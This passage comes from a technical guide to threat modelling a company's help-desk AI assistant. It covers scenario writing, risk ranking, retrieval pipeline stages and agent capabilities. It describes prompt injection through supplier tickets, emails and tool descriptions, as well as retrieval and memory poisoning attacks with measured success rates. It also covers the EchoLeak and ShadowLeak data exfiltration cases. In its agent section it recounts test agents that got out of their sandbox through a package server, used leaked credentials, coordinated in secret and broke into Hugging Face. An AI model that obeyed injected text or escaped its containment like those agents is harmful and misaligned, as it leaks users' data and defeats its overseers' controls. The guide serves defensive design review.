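- **Overestimating the system.** A customer-support employee asks whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The index contains only help-desk pages, but the assistant gives a confident answer, and the employee promises the refund.
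- **Unintended use.** A manager uses the assistant's summary of support tickets to judge an employee's performance, assuming that someone has checked it for that purpose.
- **Overreliance.** After months of good answers, employees stop opening the pages behind them. One page still describes an old backup system, and an employee who follows the assistant's advice deletes the only copy of a file.

Microsoft says overreliance typically arises because a system's design makes errors hard to spot, so overreliance is a suitable subject for a design review. A good response would be for the assistant to show which page it used and when someone last changed it, and to warn the employee before any step that deletes data. Reviewers can check whether the draft provides for that on every answer. "Employees never believe a wrong answer" is a poor response measure because the design controls only what appears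 on the screen.

Microsoft points out that models also perform differently across languages and dialects. An employee who asks for help in Portuguese might receive worse advice than a colleague who asks the same question in English. Reviewers who all work in English could easily miss this, so it helps to invite someone from another office to suggest scenarios.

### Writing alone, then meeting

These methods leave open who should write the scenarios and whether the writers should work together. A scenario profile is a set of scenarios for assessing a particular quality of a system. *An experiment on creating scenario profiles for software change* (Bengtsson and Bosch, 2000) compared profiles written by individuals, by unprepared groups, and by groups whose members had prepared individually. The prepared groups produced the best profiles. The unprepared groups did no better than individuals,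 even though they used more people's time.

Bengtsson and Bosch call their study a controlled experiment. *Design and Evaluation of Software Architecture*, a thesis that appears to report the same study, calls it a quasi-experiment, which usually means the researchers did not assign people to conditions entirely at random. The study's scenarios concerned future changes to software. The result may not carry over fully to security reviews, because engineers routinely plan such changes but many have never planned an attack.

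In *The impact of group size on software architecture evaluation* (2007), Babar and Kitchenham randomly assigned 165 people to groups of three, five or seven, asked each group to develop a scenario profile, and scored the profiles. The last column of the table shows each average score divided by the number of people in the group.

| Group size | Number of groups | Average quality score | Score per member |
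|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 362.4 | 120.8 |
| 5 | 13 | 534.2 | 106.8 |
| 7 | 10 | 444.5 | 63.5 |

Groups of five scored 47 per cent higher than groups of three, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Groups of seven also averaged higher than groups of three, but that difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect groups of seven to do better than groups of five, although it cannot show whether groups of four or six would.

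Members of the groups of three thought more highly of their results and their interaction than members of the larger groups did, but the groups of five wrote better profiles. A facilitator should therefore be wary of judging a scenario meeting by how much people enjoyed it.

Meetings also cost money, which Babar, Shen and colleagues (2019) give as a reason to study whether they are worthwhile (*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Software Architecture Evaluation Meetings*). Together, the experiments support having about five people write scenarios alone and then meet to combine them.

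For the help-desk assistant, the facilitator could send out the system description a few days ahead, ask each person for five scenarios, and give people different starting points. The security reviewer could write attacker stories, the designer could answer OWASP's questions, the operator could adapt past incidents, and the data owners could look for ways to misuse their own data. Someone from customer support could write the accidents. At the meeting, the group would merge duplicates, fill in missing parts and suggest scenarios that no one had thought of alone.

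### Ranking by impact and likelihood

If five people each bring five scenarios, the meeting starts with 25, more than a short review can trace. Reviewers usually rank them by scoring each scenario's impact and likelihood, often from 1 to 5, and multiplying the scores. Microsoft rejects this method for systems at massive scale. It uses impact to decide which scenarios get attention first and likelihood to decide what kind of response they need. People may review and escalate rare but severe failures, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

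The two rules can give very different orders. The scores below are invented.

| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's ticket causes the assistant to email out a customer record | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| An employee looks up a neighbour's record | 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| An out-of-date page costs an employee half an hour | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
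| An outsider's change to the developers' instructions makes the assistant send out records in every session | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Multiplying likelihood by impact ranks the worst event last, below one that wastes half an hour. Microsoft warns that low likelihood can create false comfort in this way. Multiplication also treats the scores as measured quantities, so an impact of 4 counts as twice as bad as an impact of 2, although it may be far worse than that.

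Under Microsoft's rule, the outsider's change comes first. Because it is unlikely, the team might respond by having a second developer read every change to the instructions. The supplier's ticket comes next and needs an automatic control, because suppliers file tickets every day and nobody could read them all closely enough.

Microsoft's main argument concerns scale. It says that a failure that happens once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. The expected number of failures is the number of interactions multiplied by the chance of failure in each:

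| System | Interactions per day | Expected failures per day | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help-desk assistant | 400 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| A large online service | 10 million | 10 | 3,650 |
| A global service | 3 billion | 3,000 | About 1.1 million |

The first row assumes 250 working days a year and the others assume 365. A failure rate that is tolerable in one system can be an emergency in another. At 400 questions a day, the company would expect one such failure every ten years, while the global service would expect one roughly every 29 seconds.

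The mistake in this arithmetic is using the chance per interaction as the likelihood. A team can still multiply impact by likelihood if it estimates how often an event will happen across the whole system. If the global service used the expected number of failures per year, the one-in-a-million failure would rise towards the top of its list.

There are three better reasons for putting impact first. A new assistant has no history, so a team's estimate of a rare failure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The one-in-a-million figure also holds only for ordinary use, not for an attacker who keeps trying. Finally, some losses are too large for a company to recover from, however rarely they happen.

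There is still a good case for keeping likelihood in the ranking, because many scenarios end in the same harm and impact alone cannot separate them. A thief could steal a customer record by breaking into the server room, and a supplier could get the same record with a ticket. Schneider, who ranks by both impact and likelihood, similarly considers an attack that requires physical access to a data centre less urgent than one that anybody can launch by email.

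Likelihood also matters for small harms that add up. If 12 employees each lose half an hour every working day to out-of-date pages, the company loses 1,500 hours a year. A team that ranked by impact alone might never reach that problem. Estimating impact also involves guesswork, since a determined reviewer can extend almost any scenario until it ends in disaster.

A sensible compromise for a small company is to require reviewers to trace every scenario that would break a "never do" boundary, however unlikely it is. In the table, that means every scenario except the out-of-date page. The reviewers then rank the remaining scenarios by impact and expected frequency per year, and trace as many as time allows. This prevents common nuisances from displacing rare disasters on the list.

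### Checking coverage and knowing when to stop

A ranked list can still have gaps, because people tend to write about the threats they already know. The facilitator should compare the list with the system description before anyone starts tracing. For the help-desk assistant, the comparison might turn up these gaps:

| What the list should include | Gap | Scenario or reason to add |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario starting from each source that outsiders can influence | Nothing starts from the customer records | A customer types an instruction into an address field |
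| A scenario using each tool and outbound channel | Nothing involves the model provider | The provider keeps prompts that contain customer records, and an intruder reads them |
| A scenario that would break each "never do" boundary | Nothing saves a supplier's instruction to memory | A ticket tells the assistant to remember a false support address |
| A scenario or a written reason for each threat family that OWASP's path selects | Nothing covers code execution | Record that the assistant has no tool for running code |
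| A scenario for each of Microsoft's accident patterns | Nobody has considered unintended use | A manager uses ticket summaries in a performance review |

Schneider also checks his threat models against four features of agents: unpredictable output, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents. The last does not apply to the help-desk assistant, but the identity check should lead someone to write a scenario in which the record tool opens a record that the employee could not open.

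No list of scenarios is complete. OWASP phrases the last of the four threat-modelling questions as "Did we do a good enough job?", which allows a team to stop before it has thought of everything. But the team needs to decide in advance what "good enough" means, or it will stop when the meeting runs out of time.

The help-desk team could stop writing scenarios once it has closed every gap in the coverage check and a full round of suggestions, one from each participant, has added nothing new. A suggestion counts as new only if it has a new source, reaches a new part of the system or causes a new kind of harm. A suggestion that a supplier might hide the same instruction in white text instead of small print meets none of these conditions, so the team can record it as a variation.

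The final round works best at the start of a second session, because people also run out of suggestions when they are tired. Even then, a group may be silent only because its members share a blind spot. A small team can borrow the idea of ATAM's second round and invite one outsider, such as a supplier manager.

Tracing needs its own time limit. Reviewers must finish tracing every scenario that would break a "never do" boundary, even if that takes another meeting. They can leave lower-ranked scenarios untraced when time runs out, but the scribe should keep those on the list and note who will decide whether to return to them.

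## Scenarios for retrieval

Outsiders can write text that the help-desk assistant retrieves. The supplier's ticket with hidden instructions is one result, but a document can cause other failures on its way to an answer, and some of them need no attacker. Reviewers can find them by following a document through seven stages:

1. **Ingestion.** The indexing software copies the document into the system.
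2. **Splitting.** The software cuts the document into passages, often a paragraph or two long.
3. **Embedding.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. **Indexing.** The software stores the passages and their vectors for searching.
5. **Retrieval.** When an employee asks a question, the search software embeds it too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors.
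6. **Prompt assembly.** The program adds those passages to the model's input.
7. **Answer.** The model writes an answer, and the chat window displays it.

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places the two essential trust boundaries at ingestion, where outsiders' documents enter, and at prompt assembly, where retrieved passages reach the model. In OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, LLM08, covers poisoned data, unauthorised access, leaks between users who share an index, and recovery of text from embeddings. Hidden instructions come under LLM01, so a team that worked through LLM08 alone could miss the supplier's ticket.

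### Ingestion: false content in the index

A supplier files a ticket stating that the company's password-reset page has moved to a new address, which the supplier controls. The ticket contains no instructions to the assistant. When an employee asks how to reset a password, the assistant finds the ticket and passes on the false address. Reviewers should ask which topics the assistant may use each source for. For example, a supplier's ticket is a reasonable source of information about that supplier's printers but a poor one for password resets.

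Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how well such planting works. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the document store. The attacker cannot read the store or query the language model. To succeed, a planted text has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval.** The search must return the text for the chosen question. If the search returns five passages, the text only has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine passage.
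- **Generation.** The text must steer the model to the false answer. The researchers test this by giving the model the planted text as its only passage.

The two conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question matches the search very well but gives the model no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore have a language model write about 30 words asserting the false answer, and they try again if the text fails to mislead a model. This takes about two attempts on average. They then put the question in front of that text.

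They tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets, planting five texts per question and retrieving five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a store of about 2.7 million passages. It succeeded on 99 and 91 per cent in the other two datasets, whose stores are larger. Their comparison with simpler attacks on Natural Questions shows why both conditions matter:

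| Planted text | Average number among the five retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 5.0 | 3% |
| Text optimised only to force the false answer | 0 | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 2.4 | 69% |
| The question followed by the false statement | 4.8 | 97% |

This test favoured the attacker because the planted texts were short enough not to be split, users asked exactly the question the attacker expected, and planted passages made up almost all of the retrieved text. Researchers have since changed each of these conditions.

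### Splitting: passages that lose their context

An internal page on resetting a router begins with a warning that the procedure erases the router's settings, then lists the steps. The retrieval software puts the warning and the steps in separate passages, and the search returns only the steps. An employee follows them and disconnects a branch office.

Reviewers should check which labels are kept with each passage when a document is split. The document's title, source, date and access rules are not automatically copied to every passage, and later controls depend on them. For example, if a passage is stored without the name of the supplier who wrote it, the program cannot treat it as a supplier's text.

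Splitting documents can also damage a planted text. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, cut documents into passages of 128 characters. The best fragment of a typical PoisonedRAG text kept only about 32 per cent of the whole text's similarity to the question. They then tested a system that also used a reranker, a second model that rescores the search results and keeps the best. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88 to 13 per cent.

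An attacker who adapts can get past that defence. Nie and colleagues designed texts in which each fragment makes sense alone and is likely to score well with rerankers, and their attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time in the same system. Their main version assumes that the attacker has open models similar to those in the target. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to the target. It trains a small language model to write planted texts that still work when cut at an unexpected point. With one text per question and Llama 3 8B answering, the attack succeeded on 88 per cent of a set of Harry Potter questions, compared with 54 per cent for the best earlier attack.

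Hu and colleagues found that reranking made little difference, whereas Nie and colleagues treat it as a main reason why older attacks fail. Differences between their systems may explain the disagreement. Nie and colleagues tested a reranker that discards passages, and they introduced splitting and reranking together. Hu and colleagues describe a reranker that reorders passages the model will read anyway. A team that has a reranker should find out whether it discards passages or only reorders them, and should not record either splitting or reranking as enough to stop a capable attacker.

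### Embedding: text recovered from vectors

A contractor with access to backups copies the assistant's vectors. The company had protected the vectors only weakly because it assumed nobody could read a list of numbers.

Vectors have to preserve much of a passage's meaning for the search to work. If the contractor knows which embedding model the company uses, they can embed a guess such as "the finance director's laptop was stolen" and look for a close match. An attacker can also train a model to turn vectors back into text, an attack OWASP calls embedding inversion.

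Reviewers should check whether the vectors have the same protection as the documents behind them. Many systems store the passages in plain text beside the vectors, so a thief doesn't need to invert the vectors. Inversion matters more if a team sends only vectors to an outside database provider and assumes that this keeps the contents private. The help-desk assistant keeps its index on the company's own servers, so its reviewers should concentrate on backups and on who can export the store.

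### Indexing: shared stores and deleted documents

Suppose the company offers the assistant to a sister company and puts both companies' tickets in one index. Each company is a tenant, an organisation that shares a system with others but should not see their data. A developer adds a second search function and forgets to restrict it to tickets from the employee's company. An employee asks about a network fault and receives passwords from the sister company's tickets.

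Reviewers should ask what keeps the tenants' data apart when a programmer makes a mistake. If the tenants share an index and each passage is labeled by tenant, every search must apply the right filter. Separate indexes with separate accounts cost more to run, but a forgotten filter exposes nothing. Reviewers should ask the same question about saved answers, because a program that reuses them to save money might give one company's answer to the other.

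Ordinary software faults have exposed users' data to other users of shared AI services. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) cite a case in which problems with ChatGPT's open-source components leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. The fault was not in a retrieval index, but it shows why reviewers should trace programming errors as well as attacks. The assistant currently serves one company, so its team can rule out this scenario in one sentence and revisit it if a second company joins.

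Deleted documents need a scenario even in a single company. On Monday morning, the security team deletes a page recommending a program it now knows is unsafe. The indexing software rebuilds the index only on Saturdays, so the assistant keeps recommending the program all week. If the assistant answers 400 questions a day and one in a hundred concerns that program, it will give about 20 unsafe answers over five working days.

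The draft does not specify when a deleted ticket leaves the index, so reviewers can see without an experiment that the system could keep retrieving it. They should ask for a maximum delay and the method of removal. The software has to find every passage it took from the ticket, including any in saved answers, so each passage needs the ticket's identifier. Urgent removals may need a faster method than the weekly rebuild.

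### Retrieval: permissions and targeted searches

An employee asks whether the help desk will be open in December. The best match is a restricted page about plans to close the department, and the assistant summarises it. The draft allows this failure without any attack, because the assistant searches under its own account rather than the employee's.

The team's "never do" boundaries do not yet rule it out, because they protect customer records but not pages. The reviewers should extend them to cover anything the employee could not open without the assistant. They should then ask whose permissions the search uses and when it checks them.

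If the search picks the five best passages and then removes three that the employee cannot open, the model receives only two, even if other useful passages ranked lower. Filtering before ranking avoids this. Checking permissions after the model has read the passages is too late, because the answer may paraphrase them. The program also needs current permissions. If the index stores a copy of the permissions that it updates overnight, someone who leaves the personnel department at noon can search its files until the next morning.

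Permission checks don't block a malicious ticket that every employee may read. An attacker can write the ticket to match a likely question, but has to guess the wording. When Hu and colleagues reworded the questions, the success of earlier attacks fell by a further 40 to 50 per cent. The success of their own attack, which they had trained on several versions of each question, fell by only 7 per cent.

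Hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, may also hinder attacks that rely on planted documents. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it on about 68,000 posts from a security forum. Each attack used two planted documents, one harmless-looking and one with the harmful content. Vector search returned both among its top five results in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search did so in none.

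Thornton counted an attack as complete only if the documents also stayed out of unrelated searches, and only 3 of the 50 attacks met both conditions under vector search. When the attacker optimised the documents for keywords as well, hybrid search returned both documents in 20 to 44 per cent of attempts, on a smaller sample of the forum. Hu and colleagues report almost perfect retrieval of their planted texts by vector, keyword and hybrid search. A PoisonedRAG text should also do well in a keyword search, since it begins with the user's question. Hybrid search therefore stops attackers who have optimised their texts only for vector search, and reviewers should not assume that an attacker will have done only that.

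### Prompt assembly: passages that disagree

An internal page from 2023 has instructions for employees to install one remote-access program, and a page from this year names a different one. The search returns both. The assistant should give the current instruction, show which page it used and when someone last changed it, and mention that an older page gives a different instruction. In the draft design, the model receives both passages with no rule for choosing between them.

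The closest evidence comes from Korn's *Architecture Matters* (2026). Korn took 921 factual questions for which the search already found a correct passage and added one false passage per question. The first version of the false passage was a plainly written contradiction, meant to represent outdated or mistaken documents. The second used an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), in which the attacker can add only one text per question. In that text, the attacker claims that many outdated sources are wrong and that the latest data confirm the false answer.

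Korn gave four systems the same language model, GPT-5-mini. The table includes only cases in which the false passage reached a system that had answered the question correctly without it.

| System | Misled by a plain contradiction | Misled by a passage that discredits the others |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages, one answer | 49% | 82% |
| An agent that can search again | 15% | 44% |
| Ten models that each read one passage and then debate | 45% | 46% |
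| A model that writes code to examine about 2,600 passages | 16% | 24% |

A single false passage among ten can therefore be enough to mislead a simple system, even without PoisonedRAG's crowded prompt. But the result also depends on retrieval. The search found the plain contradiction for only 61.5 per cent of questions, and the simple system gave the false answer in 52.1 per cent of those cases. Multiplying the two gives 32 per cent, close to the overall rate of 32.8 per cent that Korn measured. A reviewer can reduce the risk either at retrieval or when the system answers.

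The help-desk assistant resembles the agent in the second row, because it can search again. Searching again may help less in a company's index than in Korn's test. It helps if most sources are right, but a company may have five old pages repeating the former instruction and one new page correcting it. Korn's false passages were also never true, while an old page was once correct and may still carry the name of a respected department. Of the other two designs, the debating models failed to answer 41 per cent of questions even without a false passage, and the last system may have done well simply because genuine passages heavily outnumbered the false one.

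Telling a model to be careful can make it endorse false claims more often. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, with one planted passage among five. The share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35 to 61 per cent on one set of 100 questions and from 42 to 55 per cent on another. Their main test used Llama 3 8B, a small model, and a stronger one might behave differently. Reviewers should still want test results before they accept an instruction to the model as a control.

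A defence called TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then tries to resolve conflicts, did much better. On the first set, it reduced endorsement from 35 to 11 per cent. But when Dahal and Xiong counted every answer that contained the false claim, they found 60 out of 100 both before and after, which made the defence appear useless. Many of the later answers mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. A scenario's response measure should therefore specify whether the assistant must avoid mentioning a false claim or only avoid endorsing it.

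The number of planted passages also changes which defences work. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual search scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 misleading answers when one passage was false and none when all five were, probably because no genuine passages remained for comparison. If one supplier can file many tickets, reviewers should trace the scenario with five planted tickets as well as one.

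The choice of model matters too. Thornton tested five models on 15 scenarios each, putting planted documents directly into the prompts. GPT-5.3 produced the harmful instructions in 7 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. The samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to justify reopening these findings when the model changes.

### Answer: EchoLeak and hidden instructions

A retrieved passage can also contain instructions that the model may follow. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which uses an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before its public disclosure in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public accounts in *EchoLeak*.

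An attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. The search fetches the email together with internal files, and the model follows the instructions. It places confidential details in the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer. The chat window tries to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carries the details to the attacker.

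Each control on this route rested on an assumption that failed:

| Boundary crossed | Control in place | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| From an outside sender to the assistant's sources | A classifier that looked for injected instructions | Malicious instructions would look different from ordinary requests |
| From retrieved text to the model's decisions | No effective separation between the email and internal files | The model would use the email as information and not obey it |
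| From the model's answer to the chat window | A filter that removed outside links | The filter would recognise every way of writing a link |
| From the chat window to the internet | A rule that allowed images only from approved domains | Approved domains would not fetch outside addresses on request |

The second row contains the main design error. The prompt contained both confidential files and the text of an email that anyone could have sent, and that text could influence what the model did with the files. Permission checks would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to open the files Copilot was reading.

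Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack fails if the assistant never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They recommend using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user asks. This default would make the assistant less useful, since a project's history may be in its suppliers' emails. They also recommend filters, labels on outside text and tighter rules for loading images. They ran no tests, so their ratings of these defences are theoretical.

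Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the route worked in a widely used product, but not of how often attackers use it.

The danger was already known in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability, discovered in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot search an inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that fault in July 2024, six months before the EchoLeak report. The fix closed one route for sending data out, but the model still followed instructions in emails.

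*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and laptops could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the fault in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

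These cases add a scenario for the help-desk assistant that was easy to miss because of the email tool. The draft lets the chat window display any text. Even if the team removed the email tool, a supplier's ticket could contain instructions for the model to look up a customer and put the record in an image address. Reviewers should ask whether displaying an answer can cause a request to an outside server, and whether the record tool needs to be available while a supplier's text is in the prompt.

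### Scenarios, questions and controls

| Stage | Scenario | Design question | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A supplier's ticket gives a false password-reset address | Which questions may each source answer? | Approved sources for sensitive topics; source labels; limits on tickets per supplier |
| Splitting | The search returns a procedure without its warning | What does each passage carry with it? | Splitting by section; titles, warnings, sources and dates copied to each passage |
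| Embedding | A contractor copies the vectors from a backup | Do vectors have the same protection as the documents? | Encryption; restricted exports; the same access rules as for the originals |
| Indexing | A search without a filter returns another company's tickets | What separates tenants if a programmer makes a mistake? | Separate indexes and accounts; a filter that every search must pass through |
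| Indexing | The assistant recommends a program from a deleted page | How soon does every copy disappear? | Document identifiers on passages; a maximum delay; an urgent removal route |
| Retrieval | An employee receives a summary of a restricted page | Whose permissions apply, and when does the program check them? | Filtering by the employee's current permissions before ranking |
| Prompt assembly | An old page and a new page disagree | Which source takes priority, and does the employee learn of the conflict? | Page owners and review dates; priority for current pages; sources shown in the answer |
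| Prompt assembly | A ticket tells the model to look up and email a customer record | What can the model do after reading an outsider's text? | No record or email tools while that text is in the prompt; approval for outgoing email |
| Answer | The chat window sends a customer record out in an image address | Can displaying an answer contact an outside server? | No automatic loading of outside images; a restricted answer format; checks on approved domains that fetch other addresses |

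## Scenarios for agents

A system that only retrieves and answers can mislead an employee or leak a document. An agent can also act on what it reads, so its scenarios depend on what it can do. OWASP has published a threat model of an "enterprise co-pilot", an agent connected to an employee's email, files and calendar and to internal systems such as the customer database. The co-pilot is similar enough to the help-desk assistant that reviewers can borrow from its threat model. The table groups some of the threat model's examples by the capability each one requires.

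| Power | OWASP's co-pilot example | Version for the help-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | Hidden instructions make the co-pilot search the user's data and send the results out in a calendar invitation | A ticket makes the assistant add a customer's details to a routine update for the supplier |
| Acting under another's identity | The co-pilot corrupts customer records under the user's name | The assistant opens a record that the employee could not open |
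| Remembering | Poisoned memory makes the co-pilot leak data in every later session | A saved note gives the employee a false support address each time |
| Running code | An attacker runs malicious code on the machine that hosts the co-pilot | Impossible unless the team adds a tool that runs scripts |
| Working with other agents | Malformed messages between agents skip a consent check | Impossible while the assistant works alone |
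| Asking humans for approval | None | Possible once the team adds an approval step |

The co-pilot model covers 11 of OWASP's 17 threat families in 14 examples, all of which involve an attacker. Even the example of misaligned and deceptive behaviour has one, although OWASP defines that family as arising "without direct malicious input". The model does not cover resource overload or overwhelmed approvers. A team that copied it would be prepared for attacks like the supplier's ticket, but not for harm that an agent causes without an attacker.

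### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. The agents ran on an unreleased research model or on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The design was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but it failed to do either. The agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. No outsider directed them. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to complete their tests.

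METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

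These agents were instructed to attack practice software and ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a help-desk assistant would misbehave. It is useful to reviewers because it shows which design assumptions can fail, including several that are common in ordinary companies.

### Calling tools

A model's information about a tool comes from a written description that the program adds to the model's input. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, including tools that other companies run. A tool's owner can therefore put text in front of the model without filing a ticket or planting a document.

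Suppose the company connects the assistant to an outside translation service so it can read tickets in Portuguese. The security reviewer reads the tool's description in March and approves the tool. In June, the service's owner adds a sentence to the description asking for the customer's record "for better results", and the assistant starts sending records along with the text. The team's controls on supplier tickets don't apply, because the instruction came from the tool's description and not from a ticket.

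The reviewers should establish what the March approval covered. If it covered only the tool's name, the owner can change everything else about the tool without another approval. The program could keep a copy of the approved description and load a different one only after someone has read it. That would catch the new sentence, but not a change in what the service does with the text it receives. The program should also limit what it can send to each tool, since a translation tool, for example, doesn't need customer records.

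OWASP describes a similar attack that uses misleading descriptions in a shared tool registry, and recommends signed components and reviewed updates. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts seven peer-reviewed papers on the security of MCP. Neither source measures how often companies encounter a malicious tool. In the incident at OpenAI, agents stored their own content under the name of a trusted software image, which is some first-hand evidence that the contents behind a trusted name can change. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran that content.

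A tool can be unsafe even if its description is accurate. In another OWASP example, an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The help-desk assistant could make the same kind of error by sending one employee's ticket update to the whole company. A cap on the number of recipients would prevent this.

### Acting under another's identity

A warehouse employee asks about a printer, and the search returns a supplier's ticket that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant follows it, looking up a customer's record and emailing it out. Neither the supplier nor the employee has permission to open that record, but the assistant's account does, which makes this a simple case of the confused deputy problem.

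The usual remedy is for the program to pass the employee's identity to the database with each call. This protects the record when a warehouse employee asks, but not when a customer-support employee does, and she then appears in the log to have taken it. OWASP's co-pilot model includes this problem, and in another of its scenarios an attacker deliberately incriminates a user this way.

For every tool, the reviewers therefore have to decide whose permissions the call uses and what the log records. The log needs to identify the employee, the assistant and the documents that were in the prompt at the time. If it identified only the employee and the assistant, an investigator could not tell whether the request came from the support employee or the supplier.

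An agent can also use credentials that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and one agent posted them where the others could use them. The help-desk assistant searches every internal page, and employees do paste passwords into those pages. Its draft tools can't sign in to other systems, but it could repeat a password in an answer or an email. If the team later adds a tool that can sign in elsewhere, the list of the assistant's own accounts will understate what it can reach.

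### Remembering

On Monday, the assistant reads a ticket containing an instruction to remember that support has moved to a new address. It saves this as a note about the employee who happened to ask a question. On Wednesday, the ticket system's owner finds and deletes the ticket. Three weeks later, the employee asks where to send a faulty laptop, and the assistant gives the supplier's address.

A filter on new notes might catch that one, but it would struggle with a gradual attack, in which no single message has to look alarming. OWASP describes an attacker who keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. The reviewers should ask which text may cause the agent to save a note and whether each note includes its source's identifier. With that identifier, the program could delete the note when someone deletes the ticket.

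Chu reports that MINJA, an attack that plants false memories in an agent through ordinary queries alone, had an injection success rate of 98.2 per cent. That rate measures only whether the false entry gets into memory. The agent must still retrieve the entry and act on it before any harm follows. Chu found no benchmark among the surveyed papers that tests attacks lasting across sessions, so teams lack a common way to compare defences. Chu classified all 116 papers without a second person to check the coding.

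The assistant's memory can also become inaccurate without an attacker. The assistant might guess that an employee has an older laptop, save the guess, and later treat it as a fact. OWASP warns that an agent can reinforce its own false information this way.

An agent's memory may also extend beyond the store on the diagram, because anything the agent can write to and later read from can serve as memory. OpenAI found that some agents had written notes into shared infrastructure as a form of external memory, and that other agents later came across them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. The help-desk assistant emails updates on open tickets. If the ticket system files those emails, they enter the index, and any mistakes in them can appear in the assistant's search results.

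### Running code

The draft assistant cannot run code, but suppose the team adds a tool that runs short scripts to analyse printer logs. The scripts run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no internet access, but they can install software packages from an internal server that fetches them from the internet. A script then needs a file from the manufacturer's website, and the assistant finds a way to fetch it through the package server.

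On a data flow diagram, the arrow from the sandbox to the package server and the arrow from the package server to the internet together form a route out of the sandbox, though each looks harmless on its own. For every service the sandbox can contact, the reviewers should ask what that service can contact in turn, and what would happen if it had an unknown fault.

OpenAI's design had this weakness. Its test environments had no direct internet access, but the company later concluded that this restriction was insufficient when agents could reach shared services that were connected to the internet. It had already had a warning in late June, when agents gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI blocked the weak points on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found another fault in the same service and regained internet access.

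A review that records "the sandbox has no internet access" as a non-risk should also record the assumption that no permitted service can relay traffic. OpenAI now requires separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a single fault does not give the sandbox internet access.

### Working with other agents

As the workload grows, the company might split the assistant into a reading agent that summarises tickets and an action agent that looks up records and sends email. The agent that reads the supplier's text would then have no dangerous tools, but it could still pass the hidden instruction to the agent that does. For example, it might follow the instruction and write in its summary, "The supplier needs this customer's record by email." The action agent would receive this as an ordinary request from the reading agent, with no sign that it came from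 a supplier.

The reviewers should check what each message records about its sources. Under the trust rule in the system description, a message has the trust level of its least trusted source, so a summary of a supplier's ticket has low trust however many agents have rewritten it. The program has to attach the trust label, because a model that has followed instructions in the ticket may leave it out.

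Splitting approvals among agents can cause a similar failure. In one OWASP example, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with limited privileges, and each approves its part without anyone checking the whole transaction.

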